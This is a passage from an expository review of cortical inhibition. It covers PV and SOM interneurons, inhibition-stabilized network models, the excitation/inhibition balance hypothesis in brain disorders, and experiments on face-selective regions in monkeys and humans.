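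They also injected current into single neurons and measured how firing increased with it. PV activation had a subtractive effect, raising the current needed to start firing without significantly changing the slope. SOM activation had a divisive effect, lowering the slope without significantly changing the current needed to start firing.

Part of the disagreement about PV neurons probably comes from how strongly each laboratory activated them. Lee and colleagues found more sharpening where PV activation suppressed firing more, and suggested that Atallah's group had activated the neurons too weakly to see much of it. This is plausible because, with a threshold, the same operation can look like division or sharpening depending on its strength. Suppose PV neurons multiply a response by 0.8 and then subtract an amount that grows with the light's intensity. If weak light subtracts 2, firing rates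 of 40, 20 and 10 become 30, 14 and 6, which looks mostly like division. If strong light subtracts 10, they become 22, 6 and 0, which looks like sharpening.

The disagreement about SOM neurons is harder to explain by the strength of the light. In *Response-dependent dynamics of cell-specific inhibition in cortical networks in vivo*, El-Boustani and Sur (2014) proposed that the disagreement came from timing. They showed mice small squares or flashes that filled the screen, and activated PV or SOM neurons with a single 10-millisecond pulse of light while the pyramidal neurons were responding. SOM neurons responded late and weakly to the small squares, and 21 of 37 had no significant response. 21 of 23 responded to the full-screen flashes, about as quickly as the pyramidal neurons.

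PV neurons divided the responses of their targets with both small squares and full-screen flashes. SOM neurons also divided with full-screen flashes, but they subtracted with small squares, and only this combination differed significantly from the other three. Even there, a few pyramidal neurons showed division, and these tended to respond late, at about the same time as the SOM neurons.

| Experiment | Activating PV neurons | Activating SOM neurons |
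|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | mainly division | mainly subtraction |
| Atallah and colleagues | multiplication plus a shift, modest change in tuning | not tested |
| Lee and colleagues | subtraction, sharper tuning | division, no clear change in tuning |
| El-Boustani and Sur, small squares | division | subtraction |
| El-Boustani and Sur, full-screen flashes | division | division |

This suggests an explanation for the earlier results. Lee's group kept the light on throughout the visual stimulus, so SOM neurons were active at the same time as their targets and divided the targets' responses. Wilson's group used light only during the first second and measured the effect afterwards, when the SOM neurons had probably stopped responding. But small squares also make SOM neurons respond more weakly than full-screen flashes do, so timing was not the only difference between those stimuli.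 El-Boustani and Sur therefore ran another test with full-field gratings and changed only the time of the pulse. Both classes divided when the pulse was early, while SOM neurons subtracted more when it was late.

Their computer model made the same switch even though PV and SOM neurons had identical synapses. The two classes differed only in their connections. PV neurons received visual input directly, while SOM neurons received it from pyramidal neurons over a wide area. The model is evidence that a cell doesn't need special machinery to divide or subtract. The timing account is less complete for PV neurons. It doesn't explain why Lee's group saw them subtract, which El-Boustani and Sur attribute to the strength of activation.

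### How a part gets a function

Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, examines how researchers decide what a part of a circuit is for. Her main example is the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. Experimenters labelled the cells there that were active while mice explored one place, then reactivated these cells while shocking the mice in another. The mice later froze in the place they had explored first, where they had never been shocked. The experimenters concluded that the cells store memories, partly because earlier research had located stored memories in the same region. Mace counts at least six functions that fit the result. Two of them, storing the memory and holding an index to a memory stored in the cortex, are incompatible.

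She identifies two difficulties that also apply to the dispute over V1. First, researchers can't change one part of the circuit while holding the rest constant. SOM neurons inhibit PV neurons as well as pyramidal neurons, so driving SOM neurons for a long time can remove inhibition from pyramidal neurons as well as add it. El-Boustani and Sur used a single brief pulse partly to avoid this. Second, an experiment can only choose among the functions that researchers have thought of. In 2012 the candidates were that a given class of neuron always divides or always subtracts, and they did not include the possibility that it does either one depending on when the target fires.

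Mace proposes varying the experiment more, rather than making every laboratory use the same procedure. In one of her examples, Bernier and colleagues silenced the dentate gyrus while mice recalled a place where they had received shocks, and at first it seemed to play no part in recall. When they let some mice explore a similar but harmless place beforehand, the dentate gyrus turned out to help the mice tell the two places apart. El-Boustani and Sur similarly varied the size of the stimulus and the time of the pulse. The disagreement between laboratories was useful here because, if everyone had copied Wilson's procedure, they would probably have agreed that SOM neurons subtract, and might have taken much longer to find the switch.

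Behavioural experiments support the same conclusion. In Lee's experiment, activating PV neurons made mice better at telling orientations apart. But *Different Inhibitory Interneuron Cell Classes Make Distinct Contributions to Visual Contrast Perception* (Cone, Scantlen and colleagues, 2019) found that activating either PV or SOM neurons made mice worse at detecting small increases in contrast. *Context-dependent activation of V1 parvalbumin interneurons enhances visual discrimination* (Kukovska, Wilmes and colleagues, 2025) found that moderate PV activation improved easy discriminations but not difficult ones, and only in the first 120 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared. Location also seems to matter. *Laminar-specific control of response gain and orientation-tuning by parvalbumin-expressing inhibitory interneurons* (Vafaei, Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that in marmosets, PV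 neurons' control of gain and tuning depends on the cortical layer.

Olsen, Bortone and colleagues, in *Gain control by layer six in cortical circuits of vision*, found that layer 6 of mouse V1 controls the gain of neurons in the layers above without changing their tuning to orientation. A layer and a class of interneuron can both control gain, since many parts of a circuit can change the gain of one neuron.

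Activating cells shows only what they can do when light forces them to fire, but silencing them may not be a sufficient guide to their function either. *Asymmetric effects of activating and inactivating cortical interneurons* reports experiments that did both in the auditory cortex of awake mice. Silencing SOM neurons raised gain, and silencing PV neurons weakened tuning, which looks like a clean division of labour. But, as the title indicates, activating the cells did not simply reverse these effects, so an experimenter who used only one method could have reached a different account of what each class does.

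These results don't show that PV or SOM neurons perform normalization. A class of cells can divide responses when activated with light without supplying the denominator when a mask appears. To show that a class supplies it, an experimenter would have to silence the class and find that the mask no longer suppresses the response. Both classes inhibit their targets by releasing GABA, and blocking GABA-A receptors in V1 did not weaken the effect of a mask. If that result holds in mice, neither class is likely to be the main source of the mask's contribution to the denominator, even though both can change a neuron's gain.

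## Excitation and inhibition, two quantities that change together

The experiments on interneurons used light to increase inhibition in the cortex, as if this could be done without changing excitation. The two look separable because different cells produce them, and those cells release different transmitters, mostly glutamate for excitation and GABA for inhibition. A physiologist with an electrode inside a neuron can also measure the two currents separately, because they reverse direction at different voltages.

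However, the labels need some care, because GABA is not inhibitory in itself, as Parker (2022) points out in *Neurobiological reduction*. GABA-A receptors let chloride ions through the membrane, and GABA's effect depends on which way the chloride moves. Suppose a neuron sits at −60 millivolts and its chloride would be in equilibrium at −70. GABA then lets chloride in, which pulls the neuron towards −70 and away from firing. If the neuron's pumps left more chloride inside, so that the equilibrium was at −50, the same GABA would let chloride out and bring the neuron closer to firing. Even when GABA does inhibit a neuron, that neuron may itself be inhibitory, and it then suppresses other cells less, an effect called disinhibition.

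Feedback causes a bigger problem because excitatory cells drive the same inhibitory cells that suppress them. Anything that changes one population therefore soon changes the other, sometimes in a direction one would not expect from the cells' names.

### How extra drive can make inhibitory cells fire less

A model with two populations is enough to show this. Let E be the average firing rate of the excitatory cells and I that of the inhibitory cells. Each w is the strength of a connection, with the receiving population first and the sending population second, so wEI is the effect of inhibitory cells on excitatory ones. The inputs from outside are hE and hI. When the rates have settled,

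E = wEE·E − wEI·I + hE

I = wIE·E − wII·I + hI

When wEE, wEI and wIE are 2, wII is 1, hE is 10 and hI is 4, the solution is E = 6 and I = 8. If a light shines on the inhibitory cells and raises hI to 6, the solution becomes E = 4 and I = 7. The inhibitory cells fire less even though they receive more drive from outside, which is the paradoxical effect.

The light adds 2 units of input to the inhibitory cells. But E has fallen by 2, which removes 4 units of excitation, and the cells inhibit one another less, which adds back 1 unit. The net change in their input is −1.

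The input to the excitatory cells explains why the rates settle there. In this model a population's rate equals its total input, so if E falls by 2, the excitatory cells' input must also fall by 2. But the fall in E removes 4 units of the excitation these cells send one another, so the inhibition they receive must drop by 2 units, which means I drops by 1.

If wEE is 0.5 instead, the same light lowers E from 2.4 to 1.6. This removes only 0.4 units of mutual excitation, so the other 0.4 units of the fall must come from extra inhibition, and I rises from 4.4 to 4.6. The two cases meet at wEE = 1, where the loss of mutual excitation accounts for the whole fall in E and I doesn't change at all. In general, each unit added to hI changes I by

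(1 − wEE) / [(1 − wEE)(1 + wII) + wEI·wIE]

The denominator has to be positive for the network to be stable, so the sign depends only on whether wEE is above or below 1.

The value of wEE also determines whether the excitatory cells would be stable if the inhibitory cells didn't respond. If wEE is 2 and I is held at 8, raising E from 6 to 6.1 creates a deviation that doubles with each pass through the equation, so E goes to 6.2, 6.4, 6.8 and so on. If wEE is 0.5 and I is held at 4.4, raising E from 2.4 to 2.5 creates a deviation that halves with each pass, so E returns toward 2.4. Neuroscientists call a network inhibition-stabilized if its excitatory cells would be unstable with inhibition held fixed, but its inhibitory cells respond quickly and strongly enough to keep it stable.

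Two further predictions help experimenters recognize such a network. The inhibitory cells must fire more at first, since otherwise nothing would suppress the excitatory cells. If both populations respond with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, I climbs from 8 to about 8.5 within 6 milliseconds, and drops below 8 after about 12. The effect should also reverse under strong light, because firing rates can't go below zero:

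| Drive to inhibitory cells (hI) | E | I |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 14 | 0 | 7 |
| 18 | 0 | 9 |

Once the excitatory cells are silent, their input to the inhibitory cells can't fall any further, so extra drive makes the inhibitory cells fire faster. An experimenter who used only a very bright light, equivalent to raising hI from 4 to 18, would see I rise from 8 to 9 and notice nothing odd.

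The two firing rates are still separately modifiable in Sternberg's sense, but only by unlikely combinations of inputs. Raising hE and hI by 2 each leaves E at 6 and takes I from 8 to 9. To raise E from 6 to 7 without changing I, an experimenter would have to lower hI by 2 and hE by 1, so making only the excitatory cells fire more requires giving them less drive. If wEE were 0.5, the experimenter would have to raise hE by 0.5 instead of lowering it.

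### Tests in cats and mice

Surround suppression provided an early test. Ozeki, Finn and colleagues (2009), in *Inhibitory Stabilization of the Cortical Network Underlies Visual Surround Suppression*, recorded from inside V1 neurons in cats and found that the surrounding pattern decreased the inhibition a neuron received, whereas the usual explanation was that it increased this inhibition. Inhibition rose briefly when the surround appeared, and then excitation and inhibition both settled at lower levels. The model does the same when hI rises from 4 to 6.

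Haider and colleagues also recorded in cat V1 but got a different result, as *Surround suppression and sparse coding in visual and barrel cortices* recounts. They showed anaesthetized cats movies of natural scenes, and when the movie extended into the surround, the inhibitory potentials in pyramidal neurons grew by about 40 percent. *Experience-Dependent Specialization of Receptive Field Surround for Selective Coding of Natural Scenes* suggests that the circuit can settle during a drifting grating but not during a movie, which changes too continuously. In the model, a movie would keep restarting the first 12 milliseconds, when inhibition is above its old level. This could reconcile the two findings, though movies and gratings differ in many other ways. Modellers still try to explain the fall in both currents, which is one of three features of surround suppression that Obeid and Miller (2025)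 set out to reproduce in *Stabilized Supralinear Network Model of Responses to Surround Stimuli in Primary Visual Cortex*.

The cats were looking at strong stimuli, so the recordings didn't show whether the cortex also needs inhibition to stay stable when it receives little input. The type of model that Obeid and Miller used predicts that it doesn't if the input is weak enough. In *Inhibition stabilization is a widespread property of cortical networks*, Sanzeni, Akitake and colleagues (2020) tested this in awake mice facing a blank grey screen. All the inhibitory neurons in these mice carried a light-sensitive channel, and the team recorded from the upper layers of V1 while varying the brightness of a blue light.

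The light suppressed 146 of 167 neurons. This alone was weak evidence that it suppressed inhibitory neurons, because about 80 percent of cortical neurons are excitatory. To identify the inhibitory neurons, the team applied drugs that block excitatory and inhibitory synapses. With the synapses blocked, only neurons that contain the channel should respond to light, and 56 of the 167 did. Before the drugs, 91 percent of these inhibitory neurons had fired less as the light began to brighten.

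The timing fitted too. Inhibitory firing peaked 7 milliseconds after the light came on and fell below its starting level at 13 milliseconds. The peak contained an average of only 0.03 extra spikes per neuron per pulse, so it would be easy to miss in an experiment with few repetitions. Under brighter light, the inhibitory neurons fired faster again, starting at about the brightness that nearly silenced the excitatory neurons.

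Sanzeni and colleagues fitted a two-population model to these data and estimated wEE, with a median of 4.7 and a most likely value of 2.5. The exact strength is therefore uncertain, but both values are well above 1. They also found the paradoxical effect in the somatosensory and motor cortex, and it persisted under light anaesthesia, which reduced the firing of excitatory neurons in V1 from 6.4 to 3.5 spikes per second. If the mouse cortex can be stable without inhibition, this seems to happen only when activity is well below normal levels.

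Light could also make inhibitory neurons fire less without strong mutual excitation, by driving one class of inhibitory neuron that suppresses another. An earlier study of the auditory cortex explained paradoxical responses this way, with inhibitory cells in layer 4 suppressing those in the layers above. This explanation fits the V1 results poorly. Most inhibitory neurons fired less at every depth, so the team saw no sign of a group suppressing the rest. The explanation also gives no obvious reason why the same neurons fire faster again just when the excitatory neurons fall silent.

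#### Why earlier experiments disagreed

Several earlier experiments on mice had found no paradoxical effect. Sanzeni and colleagues found a likely reason when they stimulated only PV neurons and compared two ways of making them sensitive to light. In mice that had inherited the light-sensitive channel in most or all of their PV neurons, 24 of 27 identified neurons showed the effect. When a virus delivered the channel instead, only 22 of 42 did, and the average response showed no significant suppression. Counts in brain slices showed that the virus had reached about half as many cells.

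The two-population model shows why the number of stimulated cells matters. Suppose the light adds 2 units of drive to each inhibitory cell it affects. If it affects all of them, their rate falls by 1. If it affects only 60 percent, E falls by 1.2 rather than 2, so the stimulated cells lose less excitation. They also receive less inhibition from the other inhibitory cells, whose rate falls by 1.8. As a result, the stimulated cells fire 0.2 units faster, even though the network depends on inhibition just as much as before. With these weights, the light must affect more than two thirds of the inhibitory cells for the stimulated ones to slow down. *Assessing the Role of Inhibition in Stabilizing Neocortical Networks Requires Large-Scale Perturbation of the Inhibitory Population* makes the same point in its title.

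So the precision that makes optogenetics attractive can be a disadvantage here. A researcher who stimulates a few inhibitory neurons will see them fire faster, and may conclude that inhibition responds only to its own input, which is wrong for the population as a whole. A paradoxical response in PV neurons alone doesn't settle the matter either, since other inhibitory classes complicate the interpretation, and Sanzeni and colleagues rely mainly on the mice in which light drove every inhibitory neuron. *Mechanisms underlying the response of mouse cortical networks to optogenetic manipulation* warns more generally that box-and-arrow diagrams are of limited use for interpreting such experiments.

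The same feedback affects researchers who only want to switch off a piece of cortex. In *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of doing this and found that exciting inhibitory neurons worked better than driving light-sensitive pumps in the membrane. But even a local manipulation affects cells beyond those it targets, because neurons influence their neighbours.

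### Gain and stability

Inhibition prevents runaway activity and adjusts how strongly the cortex responds to a stimulus. These two functions are hard to separate in a simple network. In a single population whose net feedback, excitation minus inhibition, has strength w, an input h produces a steady rate of h / (1 − w), so the gain is 1 / (1 − w). After a disturbance, the population returns to that rate at a speed proportional to 1 − w. With w at 0.5, the gain is 2 and a disturbance shrinks to 37 percent of its size in 2 time constants. With w at 0.9, the gain is 10 but the same recovery takes 10 time constants. Raising the gain by changing w therefore makes the network less stable by the same factor.

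*Untangling stability and gain modulation in cortical circuits with multiple interneuron classes* (Bos, Miehl and colleagues, 2025) examines whether two classes of inhibitory neuron remove this constraint. The model contains an excitatory population and two inhibitory ones, PV and SOM. A stimulus drives the excitatory and PV cells, while a modulatory signal, perhaps from elsewhere in the brain, drives or suppresses the SOM cells. Gain here means how much the excitatory cells' firing rate changes when the stimulus changes, including the effects of all the feedback. The measure of stability is how fast the slowest-fading disturbance dies away.

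With only excitatory and PV cells, the trade-off remained. Gain was highest when excitatory cells fired fast and PV cells fired slowly, and stability was highest in the opposite case. Adding SOM cells made little difference to the trade-off as long as they sent signals but received none from the other two populations. In one example, SOM cells inhibited PV cells, which reduced the inhibition of excitatory cells. Driving the SOM cells raised gain by 0.12 and lowered stability by 0.03, in the model's units. Such SOM cells can only change the firing rates of the excitatory and PV cells, and each pair of rates has the same gain and stability as it had without SOM cells.

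The result changed when Bos and colleagues added a connection from PV to SOM cells. Suppressing the SOM cells slightly now raised gain by 0.35 and stability by 0.04, even though the excitatory and PV cells both fired more slowly. The model's equations suggest that the suppression weakened a feedback loop between PV and SOM cells, which now inhibit each other. When PV cells speed up, they quiet the SOM cells, which lets the PV cells speed up further. SOM cells respond less steeply to their input when they fire slowly, so the loop amplifies activity less. The PV cells then react less to the stimulus and reduce the excitatory response less, and the weaker amplification makes the network more stable.

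These calculations assume small changes around a steady state, so the team also simulated networks with large random inputs. A network counted as more stable here if its excitatory rates were lower on average and varied less. Without feedback, driving the SOM cells raised gain and increased the variance of the excitatory rate from 0.7 to 1.3. With feedback from PV cells, suppressing the SOM cells also raised gain but reduced the variance from 1.1 to 0.8.

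#### Wiring and network state

Whether an increase in SOM activity suppresses excitatory cells at all depends on the circuit, because SOM cells also inhibit PV cells. In the model of Bos and colleagues, the balance between the direct route and the route through PV cells has the sign of

wEP·wPS / (1/bP + wPP) − wES

where P stands for PV, S for SOM, and bP is the gain of the PV population. In this model a population's gain is the square root of its firing rate. Suppose wEP is 1, wPS and wPP are 0.5, and wES is 0.4. If PV cells fire at 1 spike per second, bP is 1 and the expression equals −0.07, so driving SOM cells suppresses the excitatory cells. If PV cells fire at 4 spikes per second, bP is 2 and the expression equals +0.10. Driving SOM cells now excites them, though no synapse has changed.

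This may explain some conflicting experiments. In the upper layers of mouse visual cortex, activating SOM neurons reduced the firing of excitatory neurons, but in layer 4 of the somatosensory cortex, silencing SOM neurons also reduced excitatory firing. Changing the direct connections, the inhibition among PV cells or the PV firing rate lets the model reproduce both results, so we can't tell from it which of these differs between the two areas.

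The need for inhibition depends on firing rates in a similar way. In the two-population model, wEE is the strength of the synapses multiplied by the gain of the cells that receive them. If the synapses have a strength of 0.8, excitatory cells firing at 1 spike per second give a product of 0.8, and the network would be stable with inhibition held fixed. At 4 spikes per second the gain is twice as high, so the product is 1.6 and the network would be unstable if inhibition were held fixed. Whether a network is inhibition-stabilized therefore depends on its level of activity and can't be determined from a wiring diagram alone.

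The effects of individual connections vary just as much. Strengthening the connection from excitatory to SOM cells lowered the gain in networks where SOM cells mainly inhibited excitatory cells, and raised it where they mainly inhibited PV cells. The dispute over which interneurons divide responses and which subtract from them is less surprising given that SOM modulation in the model could produce different mixtures of the two, depending on the wiring.

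Bos and colleagues show that gain and stability can rise together, but separate modifiability would require changing one without the other. Some combination of inputs might do this, because feedback onto SOM cells removes the fixed trade-off between gain and stability. Which combination worked would depend on how fast each population was already firing. For example, when excitatory cells rather than PV cells provided the feedback, driving SOM cells could raise both gain and stability from some starting points, especially if the SOM cells were already firing fast. However, the largest increases in gain still came with a loss of stability.

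The evidence also comes entirely from a model. The model omits VIP neurons, a third major class of interneuron, which inhibit SOM cells, and it treats each neuron as a single point, although SOM and PV neurons contact different parts of pyramidal neurons. An experimental test would need to change the feedback onto SOM neurons and measure both gain and the speed of recovery.

### Excitation/inhibition balance and brain disorders

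Despite these complications, the influential excitation/inhibition balance hypothesis places the two quantities on a single scale. It holds that healthy circuits keep them in proportion and that brain disorders result when one is too strong for the other. Researchers first proposed it for autism and later extended it to schizophrenia and several genetic syndromes. Some studies associate fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability, with too much excitation, and Rett syndrome with too much inhibition. The hypothesis is attractive partly because it suggests treating these disorders by strengthening or weakening GABA signalling until the balance returns.

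The two-population model shows why an imbalance would be hard to diagnose from measurements of inhibition. Suppose a drug strengthens the inhibitory synapses onto excitatory cells, raising wEI from 2 to 2.5. With the other values as before, E falls from 6 to 3.3 and I falls from 8 to 5.3. The total inhibition reaching the excitatory cells, wEI·I, falls from 16 to 13.3. Someone who measured only this total would conclude that the drug had weakened inhibition. The ratio of inhibition to excitation in those cells does rise, from 0.73 to 0.80, so a ratio can be more informative than either quantity alone. But many changes to a circuit could produce the same ratio.

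In *Beyond excitation/inhibition imbalance in multidimensional models of neural circuit changes in brain disorders* (2017), O'Donnell, Gonçalves and colleagues accept that several studies have found an upset balance, but they argue that one dimension is too few to be useful. A single scale puts epilepsy, schizophrenia and autism in the same place, since researchers have linked all three to excess excitation. It also treats all the excitatory components of a circuit as interchangeable. And it is unclear which aspect of a circuit's activity the balance is supposed to keep stable, such as firing rates, synchrony or the reliability of responses.

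They began by comparing recordings from the somatosensory cortex of normal mice and mice without *Fmr1*, the gene involved in fragile X syndrome, at three ages from 9 to 40 days after birth. They detected no difference in average firing at any age. However, in the mice without *Fmr1*, pairs of neurons were more correlated at the two younger ages, and firing rates varied more from neuron to neuron at the youngest. A scale of overall activity would miss both differences. The statistical evidence is thin, though. The p-values for these differences were between 0.029 and 0.047, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for the nine comparisons made.

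Their simulations are stronger evidence. They built a model of layers 2/3 of the same area, with 1,700 excitatory neurons and 230 inhibitory neurons of three classes, and sent it volleys of spikes from layer 4. For each neuron, they plotted the probability of firing against the fraction of layer 4 neurons that were active, which gave an S-shaped curve. Two numbers summarize the curve, its threshold (how much input the neuron needs) and its slope. They then raised and lowered 76 of the model's parameters by 20 percent, one at a time.

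Strengthening the excitatory synapses from layer 4 onto excitatory neurons lowered the threshold. Strengthening excitatory synapses among layer 2/3 neurons steepened the slope of the excitatory neurons' curves and left the threshold almost unchanged. Both changes count as "more excitation", but they alter different properties of the response. Some other parameters had little effect. Between them, the 76 parameters could move slope and threshold in every combination of directions.

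A hypothetical example shows how this could affect treatment. Suppose a healthy neuron fires with a probability of 0.27 when 15 percent of its inputs are active and 0.73 when 25 percent are. A disorder doubles the slope, changing these probabilities to 0.12 and 0.88. The neuron now fires too often in response to the stronger input, so a doctor prescribes a drug that raises the threshold until that probability returns to 0.73. But the drug can't correct the slope, so the probability for the weaker input drops to 0.05, which is further from the healthy 0.27 than the untreated 0.12 was.

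O'Donnell and colleagues also fitted a simplified model to the mouse recordings and inferred that the circuit changes were in opposite directions at different ages. If so, a drug that helped at one age might cause harm at another.

Clinical evidence has since added to the doubts. *The function of Mef2c toward the development of excitatory and inhibitory cortical neurons*, a review of a gene linked to neurodevelopmental disorders, notes that drugs that strengthen GABA-A signalling do not relieve the core symptoms of these disorders, and that withdrawal from alcohol or sedatives shifts the balance towards excitation without producing anything like them. Neither observation rules out an imbalance as a cause. A shift during early development might have lasting effects that a later drug can't reverse and that a few days of withdrawal in an adult may not reproduce. But this explanation is inconsistent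 with the simple version of the hypothesis, in which present symptoms reflect the present balance.

Researchers still use the idea of an excitation/inhibition imbalance. *Neural excitation/inhibition imbalance and neurodevelopmental pathology in human copy number variant syndromes* (Sylvester, Hensenne and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review organized around it, covering people with missing or extra stretches of DNA. Other work keeps the ratio but divides up its components. *Excitatory/inhibitory ratio disruption modulates neural synchrony and flow directions in a cortical microcircuit* (Wagatsuma, Nobukawa and Kurikawa, 2025) models the imbalance in autism and schizophrenia with three separate subtypes of inhibitory neuron. In a model like this, changes in different cells can give two circuits the same overall ratio, and a drug that restores one circuit may not restore the other.

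## Object identification in the visual system

Researchers usually assign object identification to a chain of brain areas called the ventral visual stream. In monkeys, this chain runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), low on the side of the brain. A second route, the dorsal stream, leads up to the parietal cortex. In the traditional account, the ventral stream identifies objects and the dorsal stream locates them. This account assumes that identification is a single operation, separate from the other operations of vision.

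### Core object recognition

Most physiological research concerns a narrow form of identification. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) defined core object recognition as the ability to tell an object from others after a glance of less than 200 milliseconds, despite changes in its position, size, viewpoint and background. In a typical experiment, a monkey stares at a dot while a picture of a car appears for 100 milliseconds against an unrelated landscape. The monkey then picks the car from a pair of objects. The car's position, orientation and size vary between trials, and these changes can alter the activity of V1 neurons more than replacing the car with a truck would.

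This design leaves out much of ordinary vision. The monkey has no time to move its eyes or shift its attention around the scene, the arbitrary background gives no clue to the object, and the monkey never has to reach for anything. Many researchers have also treated core recognition as a single pass from V1 to IT, without feedback. Kar and colleagues (2019) tested this with pictures that monkeys recognized easily but that networks without feedback got wrong. IT activity took about 30 milliseconds longer to reveal the object's identity in these pictures than in others, so the monkeys probably needed feedback to recognize these objects, even at a glance.

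The evidence for leaving out action is better. Goodale and Milner (1992) discussed a patient, D.F., who could not report the orientation of a slot but turned her hand correctly when she posted a card through it. Vision can therefore guide the hand even when a person cannot perceive shape. But the dorsal stream may do more than guide action. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* compared human brain activity with a network trained to categorize objects, and found a correspondence in the parietal cortex, part of the dorsal stream, as well as in the ventral stream. This is a correlation, so the parietal cortex may not help people name objects.

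Core recognition is a well-defined task, so researchers can describe it separately. That doesn't mean the brain contains a process that performs only this task.

### Selective regions and distributed patterns

Faces provide the best test of whether identification divides into smaller operations, each with its own place in the brain. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) scanned 15 people with fMRI. In 12 of them, a region of the fusiform gyrus (on the underside of the brain) responded more to faces than to objects. The region also responded more to faces than to scrambled faces, houses or hands, which ruled out some simpler explanations. They named it the fusiform face area (FFA) and, in their title, called it a module "specialized for face perception".

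Haxby and colleagues (2001) used the same kind of scanner on six people as they looked at pictures from eight categories, including faces, cats, houses and shoes. They compared patterns of activity across voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures, instead of averaging over a region. They used the patterns in one half of the data to identify the categories in the other half, and were right in about 96 percent of pairwise comparisons. They could still identify a category after leaving out the voxels that responded most to it. Even within face-selective regions, the patterns differed between categories other than faces.

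A made-up example shows why both results can be right. Suppose three voxels in the FFA respond to faces with 9, 8 and 9 units, to shoes with 3, 1 and 2, and to chairs with 1, 3 and 2. The average response to faces is more than four times the average for shoes or chairs, as Kanwisher's account requires. The averages for shoes and chairs are identical, but the individual voxel values still distinguish shoes from chairs.

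The two groups disagree less about the data than about what a pattern of activity implies. A scientist with a scanner can tell from activity in the FFA whether someone is looking at shoes or chairs, but the rest of the brain may not use that information. *Facephenes and rainbows* (Schalk, Kapeller et al., 2017) frames the dispute this way and argues that only an intervention can settle it.

### Stimulating and silencing face patches in monkeys

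Monkeys have six face-selective patches in the ventral stream of each hemisphere. In *Patches With Links*, Moeller, Freiwald and Tsao (2008) passed current through four of them during fMRI. This activated other face patches, but stimulating tissue outside the patches did not. The patches therefore look something like a structural module, although activation is only an indirect measure of wiring.

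In an earlier experiment, Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) showed monkeys degraded pictures for 54 milliseconds and had them choose between "face" and "not a face". Stimulating face-selective neurons made the monkeys choose "face" more often, and the effect was larger at more selective sites.

Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, tested a wider range of pictures. Two monkeys saw two pictures in succession and looked one way if they were the same and the other way if they were different. During electrical stimulation of a face patch, the monkeys often reported that two identical faces were different. The paper's *Reporting Checklist for Nature Neuroscience* lists effects of up to 90 percentage points. Across 18 sessions, stimulation reduced accuracy on identical faces more at sites that were more face-selective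 (correlation −0.72).

The current did not change the monkeys' answers about many non-face objects. This suggests that it did not just make them prefer the answer "different", which would have affected their answers about every kind of picture. It did change their answers about apples and cartoon houses, which somewhat resemble faces in shape or layout, and about some objects that did not activate the stimulated patch at all. Caltech's *Altered Perceptions* reports that Doris Tsao, who led the research, favours a "hybrid" of specialized and general networks for recognizing objects.

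Current spreads, however, so the effect on apples may have come from neurons next to the patch. If it came from the patch itself, it should have shrunk as the electrode moved to less face-selective tissue. The checklist gives the relevant correlations for 14 sessions:

| Pictures | Correlation, identical pairs | Correlation, different pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | −0.54 | 0.70 |
| Apples | 0.08 | 0.05 |
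| Citrus fruits | −0.31 | 0.23 |
| Pots | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Clocks | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Only the correlations for faces are statistically significant, which favours the explanation that the current had spread. But with 14 sessions, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a real but moderate relationship for citrus fruits. The effect on faces is good evidence that the patches contribute to face perception, but the effect on apples is weaker evidence that the same neurons contribute to perceiving apples.

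Silencing a patch shows whether it is needed. In *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, Sadagopan, Zarco and Freiwald (2017) injected muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons, into one face patch in one hemisphere and used imaging to check that it had reached its target. For comparison, they also made injections outside the patch. After the injections into the patch, the monkeys became worse at detecting faces but not at detecting bodies or other objects.

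This is half of a double dissociation, and the obvious place to look for the other half is a patch selective for another category. In *It is not just the category*, stimulating a body-selective patch changed how monkeys categorized inanimate objects as well as bodies, although it was expected to affect only choices between bodies and objects, and to favour bodies. The effect depended partly on where the monkeys had to look to give their answer. In the one monkey tested for this, it also changed when the electrode moved by about a millimetre. The category a patch was selective for was therefore a poor predictor of the effect of stimulating it.

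Silencing a face patch affects eye movements as well as identification. *Inactivation of face-selective neurons alters eye movements when free viewing faces* reports that injecting muscimol into the middle face patch changed where monkeys looked when they had ten seconds to inspect a picture. The monkeys in Sadagopan's experiment could also move their eyes freely, so part of their difficulty may have come from looking in less useful places. An experiment on core recognition would avoid this complication only by preventing the eye movements that the patch normally influences.

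### Patients who saw faces change

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where seizures begin, and some of these patients agree to describe what they see during stimulation. In *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception*, Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012) stimulated two face-selective sites in one man, who said that the faces of people in the room had "metamorphosed", while objects looked the same. Faces looked normal to him when they only pretended to stimulate, or stimulated nearby sites that were not face-selective.

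The man could still name pictures of famous people, though, so the current had changed how faces looked without clearly impairing his ability to identify them. Even "face recognition" may therefore combine operations that can change separately. In other studies, stimulating other face-selective regions, in the inferior occipital gyrus and the front of the fusiform gyrus, impaired patients' recognition of faces.

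Schalk and colleagues stimulated face-selective sites in another patient while he looked at various objects. He saw illusory faces on top of them, which the team called "facephenes". Stimulating nearby colour-selective sites produced illusory rainbows. He noticed no other change in the objects, and the team concluded that some regions are engaged in only one mental process. If the FFA contributed to the perception of shoes, as Haxby's patterns might suggest, stimulating it should arguably have distorted a shoe. But a patient's casual description might miss effects on objects like those found in Moeller's monkeys, which had to compare pictures directly.

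Discover's *Facephenes* describes Schalk's result as evidence that stimulating the FFA is sufficient to evoke a face, whereas earlier work showed only that disrupting it impairs face perception. It also notes that Parvizi's patient reported no facephenes. Two later results make the localization less certain:

- *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* describes a patient with three face-selective sites in the fusiform gyrus. Only one of them caused distortions when stimulated, although the other two were just 1 centimetre away. Selectivity did not show which site would matter.
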